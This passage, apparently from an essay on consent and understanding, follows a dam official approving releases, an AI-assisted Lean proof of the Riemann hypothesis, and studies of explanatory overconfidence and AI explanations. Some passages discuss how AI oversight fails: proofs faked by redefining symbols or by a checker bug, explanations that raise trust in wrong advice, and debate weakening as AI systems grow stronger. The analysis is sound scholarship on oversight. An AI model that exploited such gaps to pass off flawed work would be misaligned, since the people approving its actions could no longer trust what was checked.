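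Dougherty also thinks people can take responsibility for some of their own ignorance, as most of us do when we tick a box saying we have read the terms and conditions. A patient who can't follow an explanation of the side effects may still know that these are likely and minor, and accept them on that basis. The refugee can't do this, because nobody can accept a risk without knowing that there is one. Several recent writers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold a similar view about patients who understand poorly. Some say that these patients' consent is valid if they know their understanding is poor and withhold judgement accordingly, and others that it is valid if they want the treatment anyway.

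Bioethicists have usually been wary of blanket consent and prefer patients to decide about one thing at a time. Defenders of waivers usually argue that informed consent is a patient's right, not her duty, so she may give it up. This is easiest to accept when she can change her mind. Since 2018, US federal rules have let people who give blood for one study authorize its use in any future study. But some rights, such as the right to leave a trial, may be impossible to sign away.

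A waiver is harder to defend when the authority isn't the person's own. Anna gives away decisions about her own body, whereas the official at the dam acts for her agency. Suppose the official tells the engineers in November to open the gates whenever the forecasting system recommends it. If her agency requires her to approve each release, it presumably wants someone other than the system to decide, and she has no right to waive that requirement.

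### How much understanding each account requires

The table compares the least that a consenting person must have in mind on each account with the states that philosophers distinguish:

| Account | What the person must have in mind | Closest state |
|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | That she is authorizing; the procedure, its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives | Knowing-that about many facts, some knowing-why, perhaps a little grasping |
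| Dougherty | Probably the kind of act; its major risks and benefits; the alternatives | Knowing-that about a few important facts, perhaps a little grasping |
| Millum and Bromwich | That she is consenting; how to say yes or no; the act she is allowing | Knowing-that about the consent and the act |
| Sreenivasan | What it means to consent; roughly what will happen to her | Knowing-that about the consent and the act |
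| Blanket waiver | That the decisions are hers; who will make them; their rough limits | Knowing-that about the arrangement only |

Only Faden and Beauchamp clearly require knowing-why. Anna has to know the purpose of the operation, which means knowing that surgeons take out gall bladders like hers because the stones cause pain. She needn't understand how a stone blocks the flow of bile. She could be like the boy who knows that faulty wiring burned down his house without understanding how.

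To compare an operation with waiting, Anna has to grasp how her future depends on her answer. The pain will probably return if she says no. If she says yes, it probably won't, but she runs the risks of surgery. She can use this very small causal map, which starts from her own choice, without knowing any physiology.

According to Dougherty, Faden and Beauchamp think that understanding an action's features requires at least justified beliefs about them. A woman in a trial might correctly answer that chance will decide which drug she gets, but still expect her doctor to make sure she gets the one that suits her. She has a justified belief about randomization and would pass a questionnaire on it, yet she can't work out what it means for her. If she joined the trial because she trusted her doctor to choose, this gap affects her decision more than forgetting a minor side effect would.

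Consent sometimes doesn't require even knowing-that. Dougherty describes a patient who hears from a nurse that a doctor will pass a tube into his stomach to take a sample of cells. He insists that she is mistaken and that the tube will carry a camera, as it did last time, but says he is happy with either. The nurse is right, so the patient has a false belief about what will happen to him. He has still consented to it, because he had the biopsy in mind as one of the things he was allowing.

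The patient's easy-going answer is good enough because the surgery is on his own stomach. Sreenivasan, like Millum and Bromwich, asks what a person must understand to give up a claim of her own, and a patient may do that for poor reasons or after very little thought. When the official at the dam signs for a release, her decision affects other people. The farmers who may run short of water in August have given up no claim, and they can reasonably expect her to know more about the release than that it will involve opening some gates.

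## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: certified before it was understood

The farmers might accept a proof that the release is safe instead of an official who understands it. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject, although none of them could follow it. They accepted it because several programs had checked every step and people had checked that the conclusion was in fact the Riemann hypothesis.

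The problem, called the Riemann hypothesis, concerns the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given number can differ from a simple estimate.

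On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that the note did not contain the proof, and that Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. A written version came to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge had written that it was more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that just reading the code would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days.

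Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported on the day the proof was released that nobody yet understood its many steps. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. Human experts review Mathlib, which is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.

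### Buzzard's four checks

The certification used four tests that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. They come down to four questions:

1. Does the statement in Lean say what mathematicians mean by it?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean processes all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a different one?
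4. Is the proof valid?

The first question was mostly settled before Alpöge began, because Mathlib already contained the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put the theory of the zeta function into the library. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is:

If ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

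The clause about 1 is there because in Lean a function must have a value everywhere, even at 1, where the zeta function has none. The definition therefore gives it a value there, which nobody had deliberately chosen. Fukui reports that Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this value. If it had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Loeffler and Stoll showed that it is about −0.98, and the current version excludes s = 1.

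For the second check, dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished first and reported no errors in any of the 175,187 files (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The third check guards against tricks, such as redefining a symbol deep in the code so that the final theorem looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something trivial. Volunteers wrote a separate file that takes the statement of the hypothesis straight from Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that this statement matched the theorem Alpöge's code proves. Sutherland also had Lean list every axiom the proof uses. It listed only the three standard ones, so Alpöge and Claude had not added the conclusion as an assumption.

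The fourth check matters because Lean can have bugs. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean versions up to 4.33.1 could be made to display a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with version 4.33.1, so a clean result from that version alone would not have been very reassuring. But several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

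Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool. He published the files and the commands, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a fast enough machine can repeat the quickest check in a few minutes. This matters because Claude had helped to write the proof, and otherwise everyone would have to rely on his report.

### Understanding the statement

To carry out these checks, people had to understand what the proof was supposed to prove. They did not have to understand how it proved it. Buzzard shows on Xena why no program can take over the first task. He gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy

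aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

The statement is false, even though it looks right and compiles. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem is about positive numbers.

Buzzard (2021) wrote that proof assistants like Lean "can now understand the statement of the Riemann hypothesis". "Understand" here means only that someone has defined the terms so that the program can check proofs about them. If a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mistakenly allows zero, Lean processes it as readily as the correct version, and only a person who knows what the theorem is about will notice the mistake.

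This mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and the code would never pass. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone mistakenly wrote a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only odd numbers. An odd number raised to any power is odd, and two odd numbers add up to an even one, so aⁿ + bⁿ can never equal cⁿ. Every checker would accept this two-line proof, but the full theorem would be just as hard to prove.

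Readers have already had to check whether Lean code states the theorem a paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have been wrong about what Lean had checked.

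The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case because its statement takes one line once Mathlib has defined the zeta function. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its definitions run to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the most exotic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a list with a mistake would be false. That is decent evidence, but it would not rule out an error like the one about odd numbers.

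### What the certificate gave mathematicians

By 21 November, mathematicians who had read the certification had a true belief and excellent evidence for it. On most accounts of knowledge, they knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

Some would disagree. A week before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman discussed OpenAI's results in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians know much less than they think, because nearly all of them use theorems whose proofs they have never read.

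Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede present a subtler version of this worry in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because proofs give reasons that don't rest on anybody's word. In principle, a reader can check every step alone. They think a proof can give such reasons only if it is intelligible and shareable.

Lean gives them half of what they want, which is independence from other people's word. A person who runs a checker on her own computer relies on the machine and its software, as a biologist relies on a microscope, but she need not trust Alpöge or any other mathematician. She still has no idea why the theorem is true. Someone who works through an ordinary proof usually gains both independence and understanding, so it is easy to treat them as one benefit, but in November 2026 mathematicians had only the independence.

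Ordinary proofs do not always make it certain that a theorem is true. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, that relied on three gigabytes of computation. Fukui recounts that after years of work the referees were only "99% certain" of the proof and could not check all of it. Hales then organized a formal proof, which his team completed in 2014. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) discusses this case and the four-colour theorem, which two mathematicians proved with a computer in 1976. It argues that a proof nobody can follow certifies a fact without passing it on as knowledge "in the full sense". It would be clearer to say that such a proof passes on knowledge without understanding.

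*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) puts the complaint most sharply. According to this essay, a proof that a machine has verified but no human can read transmits a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". That may be so, but some bits are worth a great deal. Mathematicians had long known that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x, for any x above 2,657, is wrong by less than

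√x × ln x ÷ 8π

For x = 10⁴⁰, this error bound is about 3.7 × 10²⁰. There are about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, so the estimate is right to about seventeen digits. Before November, this guarantee was conditional on the Riemann hypothesis. Now anyone can use it without that condition, including people who could not follow a page of the proof.

The critics don't deny any of this, but they care about why the theorem is true. About a year before the announcement, Ellenberg told the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown that he would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof. "I just don't care that that exists," he said, as quoted by Cutts. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that Alpöge's release "doesn't answer it at all". Buzzard agreed on that point, telling a reporter four days after the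 release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," as McBurnett notes in *After the heroes* (2026). Even the certifiers ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas.

By 20 November, the Lean code had established the theorem, so people knew it was true. Whether to call the code a proof is mostly a question of what the word means. The code was a proof if a proof only has to establish a theorem, but there was no proof yet if it also has to show people why the theorem is true.

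### What it is to understand a proof

In *Mathematical Understanding*, Jeremy Avigad (2026), a philosopher and mathematician who has long worked on formal proof, tries to say what the critics were missing. He proposes that understanding some mathematics means having the abilities needed to reason with it. Understanding a proof includes being able to justify each step and to discover that proof and others like it. He quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know whether each step is correct and also why the steps come in that order.

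One of his examples is a theorem about sums of two squares. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². This always happens. The first proof is school algebra:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check this by multiplying out both sides, but it looks like a lucky coincidence. The second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The "norm" of such a number is a² + b², and the norm of a product is always the product of the norms. Since 5 is the norm of 2 + i and 13 is the norm of 3 + 2i, their product 65 has to be the norm of

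(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

which is 4² + 7². Both proofs establish the theorem equally well, and Avigad points out that if proofs were only for establishing truth, nobody would have wanted the second.

The difference shows when someone asks a new question, such as whether the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. A student who has only checked the algebra would have to start again, but one who has grasped the second proof can correctly guess that it will work if she replaces i with a square root of −2. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². The same sort of ability distinguishes a good mechanic from a driver who has memorized a rule.

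Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each inference, confirms only that every step follows, which Poincaré thought was not enough for understanding. Nobody who ran it could say which ideas mattered, what would happen if one of them changed, or what else the method might prove.

### From 17 million lines to 700 pages

The proof soon became much easier to study. On 25 November, a new Lean version appeared with 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original. According to its description, quoted in *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), Sernau produced it with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic by rewriting Alpöge's proof. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an incomprehensible AI proof may have an equivalent version that people can follow, and that length is a reasonable first measure of how comprehensible a proof is.

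Shortening the code doesn't by itself bring understanding. Three days earlier, a volunteer had proposed a change that would remove 101,512 files, mostly by merging small ones into larger ones. That would make the code easier to handle but hardly easier to follow. If Claude did much of the rewriting, the shorter version is not evidence that any person understood more than before.

Written accounts followed quickly. One early guide ran to 265 pages but assumed thirteen of the claims it needed without proof. At the end of November, Baiying Liu published a complete proof of about 700 pages. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) relies only on existing mathematical literature, not on the Lean code, and covers a whole family of functions related to zeta.

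Its introduction outlines the argument, and a non-specialist can follow the last step. Let R be a scaled measure of how far a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x exceeds its expected value. A zero to the right of the line, with a real part above 1/2, would make R too large for some values of x, so it is enough to show that R stays small. Liu estimates one volume from above and from below, and comparing the two estimates gives

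D(A − 3L) ≤ n(A − mR + L) + 2DI

D and n are dimensions, with n at most D and very close to it. A is very large, while L and I are error terms. Because n is no larger than D, A drops out on rearranging, and R is at most about

(4L + 2I) ÷ m

The number m, the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts, is about √x. So, after rescaling, the excess shrinks roughly like 1/√x, just fast enough to rule out zeros to the right of the line. A symmetry of the functions then rules out zeros to the left.

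A reader who follows this much can answer at least one what-if question. If the chain had only about x^(1/4) links and nothing else changed, the excess would shrink more slowly, and the argument would rule out only zeros with a real part above 3/4. She has some grasp of why the length of the chain matters, but she can't say why the two estimates hold. Proving them takes up most of the 700 pages.

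Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length √x. Avigad deliberately leaves open whether the abilities that make up understanding belong to a student, a neural network or a whole community, so on his account Claude may have understood part of the proof before any person did. On 29 November, Liu and Axiom separately published proofs that use the same general strategy to extend the result to another family of functions. Applying an idea to a similar case is one of the best signs of understanding on Hills's list. However, Liu acknowledges help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including with reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much of the ability was Liu's own.

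Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why it is true, and says mathematicians owe this debt because methods spread only through minds. The extensions of 29 November suggest that methods may now spread partly through AI systems too, but people were plainly eager to understand the proof. Within days of the certification, three mathematicians proposed a large open collaboration whose goals included a human-readable proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about the proof. A complete written argument existed by then, though few of them can have had time to read it.

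On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the president of the American Mathematical Society posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who had attempted a different proof without AI. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, by Masullo's own account, the manuscript was far from ready, so for a few days nobody could rely on the version that a person had written for other people to read.

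### Approving an action without an agreed statement

Accepting the theorem was safe because experts had agreed on its statement before anyone had a proof. Fukui concludes that the real review now happens when the statement is written, and that a proof deserves more scrutiny if its author also chose what to prove. People who approve actions seldom have an agreed statement to check them against.

Suppose the forecasting system above the dam attaches a proof to its recommendation, and several independent checkers accept it. The proof shows that if 600 cubic metres of water flow into the lake every second for ten hours, and the gates release 200, the lake will rise by less than 2 metres. This is true, since the lake will rise by 1.44 metres, but the statement leaves out the village below the dam, which will flood if the tributary is carrying 80 cubic metres per second. As with the version of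 Fermat for odd numbers, the proof is faultless but does not answer the question that matters. The official can notice this without following any of the proof, if she understands the statement and knows that the village is there.

She also has to check the assumption that follows the word "if". Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, learned how much can depend on an assumption after trying to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee doubted the sixty-page manuscript and suggested writing the argument in Lean. Lean accepted it only with one claim added as an assumption, and Fukui then saw that the manuscript had never proved that claim. The official's proof likewise assumes an inflow of 600. That figure depends on the weather, so she has to ask the river station about it rather than run another checker.

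A longer statement could include the village and a range of possible inflows. Including the farmers would be much harder, because a program can prove that a release is best only after someone has defined "best". That means deciding how many dry fields to accept for a given reduction in the risk to the town. Number theorists agreed long ago on what the zeta function is, but the town and the farmers may never agree on what "best" means.

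If the forecasting system chose the definition as well as the release, the official has more to check than the mathematicians did. She could start by listing the outcomes she most wants to avoid, such as water over the dam, a flooded village and empty irrigation channels in August, and then check whether the statement covers each one.

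## Experiments on people who think they understand an explanation

The official at the dam can check what a proof leaves out only if she understands the statement it proves, and she may feel sure she understands it when she doesn't. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand zippers, toilets and bicycles, which are much simpler than a reservoir.

### Zippers and can openers

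Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the mistake in 2002 and named it the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out what their participants did:

1. They learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood how each of 48 things works, such as a zipper or a can opener.
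3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these things.
4. They answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Other researchers later used data from two of the studies to calculate a drop of 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average later rating would be below about 69% of the earlier ones. Ylikoski (2009) adds in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance.

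People judged their knowledge much more accurately when the questions were about national capitals, the plots of films or how to cook pasta. One likely reason is that they can quickly check such knowledge by trying to recall it, as with the capital of Austria. Keil pointed out that people seldom have to explain how a device works, so they have few failures to learn from, and that they don't know in advance what a complete explanation would include. They may also know what a part is for and assume that they know how it works. For example, a driver who knows that the brakes stop the car may never have thought about how pressing the pedal slows the wheels.

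Much of what the official needs to understand is the kind of thing people think they understand better than they do. She might not notice that she has no idea what makes the tributary rise, though she would notice at once if she had forgotten its name.

### How much of the drop is real

People rated their understanding of something lower after they tried to explain it. Both ratings measure how well people feel they understand, so only a test can show that the first was too high. Rebecca Lawson asked people to draw a bicycle or pick out a correct drawing of one. Most, including many experts, got the position of the pedals, chain or frame wrong, although these parts are all visible on a bicycle.

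Some of the drop may come from the wording of the question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, argue that people misread the first rating question, and rate themselves more accurately when it is clearly about the mechanism. For example, "How well do you understand how a stapler works?" could be read as asking how to use one. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, had 329 students rate their understanding of 41 devices. Half the students saw pictures of the whole devices and gave an average rating of 5.37 out of seven. The other half saw pictures with the parts exposed and gave an average of 4.22. The students were randomly assigned, so the two groups presumably knew about equally much, and the pictures changed only what they had in mind when they rated themselves. But this ambiguity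 can't be the whole explanation, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which people don't operate.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked whether people have to explain a thing to become less sure of it. Their participants rated six things, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In two of the three experiments, some participants explained nothing and only copied out a paragraph describing a bedroom. The table gives the average drop on a seven-point scale:

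| Experiment | People | Thing they explained | Things they didn't explain | After copying the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 0.39 | 0.54 | (not included) |
| 2 | 327 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 264 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

In the second experiment, copying a description of a bedroom lowered people's ratings of their own understanding about half as much as explaining did. Copying can't reveal a gap in anyone's knowledge of zippers, so part of the usual drop seems to come from rating the same thing twice. The rest is a real effect of explaining, but it isn't specific to the thing explained, since people who had tried to explain a zipper also became less sure that they understood snow. Perhaps failing at one explanation makes people more modest in general.

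Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, objects that Meyers and colleagues had people give all their second ratings on one page, which encourages comparisons. But in Wilson's own experiment, ratings also fell for devices that people hadn't explained, and they fell even more than for devices people had explained. In a second experiment, ratings were still somewhat lower a week later. Wilson mentions a rival explanation, regression to the mean. People who happen to rate themselves very high the first time tend to give a more moderate rating the second time. That could explain why the highest ratings fall, but the lowest should rise for the same reason, so it doesn't easily explain a fall in the average.

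Later studies keep finding the illusion, even among people who might expect to escape it. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, so a degree in hydrology might not protect the official. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports the illusion again in three studies with 607 people. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion, so the official's authority probably does little to worsen it.

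The British Psychological Society describes nine studies in which people spent a few seconds reflecting on whether they could explain an object to an expert, step by step and with no gaps, before rating how well they understood it. This lowered their ratings almost as much as writing out a full explanation did. An official could do the same before she signs. She would not understand the release any better, but she might realize that she needs to ask a question.

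### The feeling and the understanding

Philosophers of science had already distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. In the 1960s Carl Hempel was reluctant to tie explanation to understanding, because people then thought of understanding largely as a feeling. He observed that an answer can end someone's puzzlement and still be useless to science because nobody can test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of conspiracy theorists, who may have a rich sense of understanding. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A mechanic may trace a fault in an unfamiliar engine and correctly predict what a new part will do without a moment of insight.

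People can also feel that they understand something after learning little or nothing about it. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane and became more confident that they could land one safely themselves. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In other studies, people thought they understood something better after hearing that scientists understood it. An official who believes that the forecasting system understands the river could easily come to feel that she does too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI will make such illusions more common, because people tend to think they know what they can look up.

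Ylikoski connects Keil's experiments with the philosophers' distinction. Like Hills, he treats understanding as an ability, shown by controlling a thing, predicting it or explaining it. The feeling of understanding is only a fallible sign of this ability. It is useful mainly as a signal to stop looking for more information, and everyone needs such a signal. The philosopher J. D. Trout concluded from people's overconfidence that philosophers should give up the notion of understanding, but Ylikoski disagrees. He seems right, since the unreliability of the feeling is no reason to doubt that understanding exists.

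An official approving an action may feel too soon that she understands it, and stop asking questions. Writing down her reasons may not prevent this. In the experiments reported in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, people who explained in detail how a policy would work then rated their understanding of it lower, and their views became more moderate. Listing reasons for their preferences had neither effect. Humiston, in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, notes that other researchers have not consistently found the change in political views, so the drop in rated understanding is the more reliable result. That drop suggests that the official might be less sure of herself if the approval form asked her to describe what the water will do, hour by hour, after the gates open. A form that asks only for her reasons might leave her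 as confident as before.

### Explanations that come with AI advice

AI systems can now attach a fluent explanation to every recommendation, and these explanations reliably make people feel that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants looked at charts meant to show how an AI system makes its decisions. When a language model added an explanation in words, average ratings rose by 0.35 for understanding and 0.26 for trust. Participants were rating how well they felt they understood, so the increase can't show whether anyone had learned how the system works.

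According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Michael Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations of an AI system's decisions felt that they understood it, but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Critics feared this when they called such explanations "fool's gold". The result counts strongly against letting an approver certify her own understanding. It does not count against requiring her to understand, since these people felt that they understood the system but lacked the ability to predict its decisions.

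Researchers use a similar test for language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people read a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and its justification, then predict how the model will answer an altered version of the question. Only two of the 28 participants had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI, and few officials would have more. This is the kind of what-if test that separates a mechanic from a novice driver, but it measures understanding of the adviser. Someone could predict every recommendation the forecasting system will make and still not know which ones would flood the village.

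An approver most needs to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They had people solve three kinds of task with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People and the system together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

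Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an adviser makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86 |
| With explanations | 79 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 86 |

The number of correct decisions stays the same, but the person now lets through 13 mistakes instead of 10. If wrongly approving an action does far more harm than wrongly rejecting one, as when a surgeon is about to remove a kidney, the explanations have made things worse. Bansal and colleagues' finding is therefore evidence against treating an on-screen explanation as a safeguard. It doesn't show whether people who really understood the task would have caught more of the mistakes.

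Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that this is why explanations so often fail to help. If a program proposes a route through a maze, anyone can trace the route and see whether it reaches the exit. If a program refuses a loan and lists the features it weighed most heavily, a loan officer learns something about the program but still can't tell whether the applicant would have repaid. Fok and Weld think that most tasks are more like the loan, and that no method of explanation will change this.

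They also distinguish two ways of judging whether someone was right to rely on advice. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice was correct, and strategy-graded reliance by whether relying on it was a sensible policy. If the official relies on the old program, which is usually wrong but happens to be right tonight, that reliance is appropriate by the first standard but not the second.

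If Fok and Weld are right, understanding helps an approver when it lets her check what she is told. The formula for the lake lets the official check the recommended release but not the inflow forecast. A clear account of how weather models work would probably make her more confident in the forecast without helping her spot a bad one.

Researchers now design experiments to test explanations on people who can't solve the problem alone. A person who can solve it doesn't need the explanation, so her good decisions would make the explanation look more useful than it is. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used difficult exam problems and controlled how often the AI system was right. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately had to give it before they saw the system's. The others went straight to the system's answer and explanation. Some of the explanations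 were meant to make readers more critical of the answer, so that they would trust it only as much as it deserved.

### Judging a debate between two AI systems

A second AI system can also give people a critical view by arguing against the first. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two language models argued for different answers over several rounds, and could quote passages that software had checked against the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

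This measures correct acceptance, and it counts against requiring approvers to understand. The judges were usually right about a story they hadn't read and so could hardly have understood. The quotations probably helped because they gave judges something to verify, as Fok and Weld would expect. A judge might see from one passage that the captain lied about the cargo without knowing why he lied.

Later results are less encouraging. Earlier studies often compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is right only half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that a modern AI system, by contrast, is meant to give the right answer and usually does. In two studies, people questioned such a model freely, and some of them got extra help in judging its answers. The help brought no overall improvement. The researchers also knew of no published test in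 which any such method had given human judges an advantage over freely consulting a leading model.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges followed debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The researchers asked for the judges' opinions beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. In this setting, judges who were highly confident after a debate were also more often right. But the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten, which is far too often for someone approving releases from a dam.

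The same experiment came close to testing understanding, because someone who has grasped why an answer is right should do better on a closely related question. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and the researchers conclude that the benefit of debate carries over. But they report a p-value of 1.0 for this rise, so their data give no real evidence that it was more than chance. The debates may have helped people accept the right answer without helping them understand it.

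Careful reading isn't enough to protect a judge either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people recruited online each judged a debate about who was guilty in a story. They had to spend a minimum time on every turn and earned a bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a check on the story or read faster than 400 words a minute. They concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate, and these precautions make skimming an unlikely cause.

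*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues, who compared ways of overseeing an AI system in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system became stronger. The 88% that Khan and colleagues found came from models of early 2024, so it may be a poor guide to how people would do with today's models.

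### An experiment for approvers

Most of these experiments measure either how well people understand or how well they judge advice. To find out whether approvers need to understand, researchers would have to measure both in the same people.

They could do this with the reservoir. Suppose 200 officials each rule on 40 recommended releases taken from past storms. Thirty of the recommendations are sound, five contain an error that the formula for the lake would expose, such as a missing zero, and five rest on a bad forecast. First, a randomly chosen half of the officials spend an afternoon working through other storms until they can answer new what-if questions. The other half spend the afternoon on something unrelated. The random choice matters because officials who already understand the lake may also be more careful.

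The experiment would give good evidence for requiring understanding if the trained officials refused more of the five releases with errors but no more of the sound ones. The evidence would be much weaker if untrained officials did just as well with a one-page checklist, because the agency could then hand out checklists instead. The result would count against the requirement if the trained officials overruled sound advice because they trusted their own rough model more than a better one.

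Training on the lake won't help officials recognize the five bad forecasts, but an official who knows how much depends on the forecast may be more likely to ask for a second one. The researchers should let every official ask for one, and should record who does.

They should also have all the officials rate their own understanding before the first recommendation. If the ratings barely predict who catches the errors, the agency will know not to rely on an official's claim that she understands.

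## The human overseer of an AI system: what law and field research require

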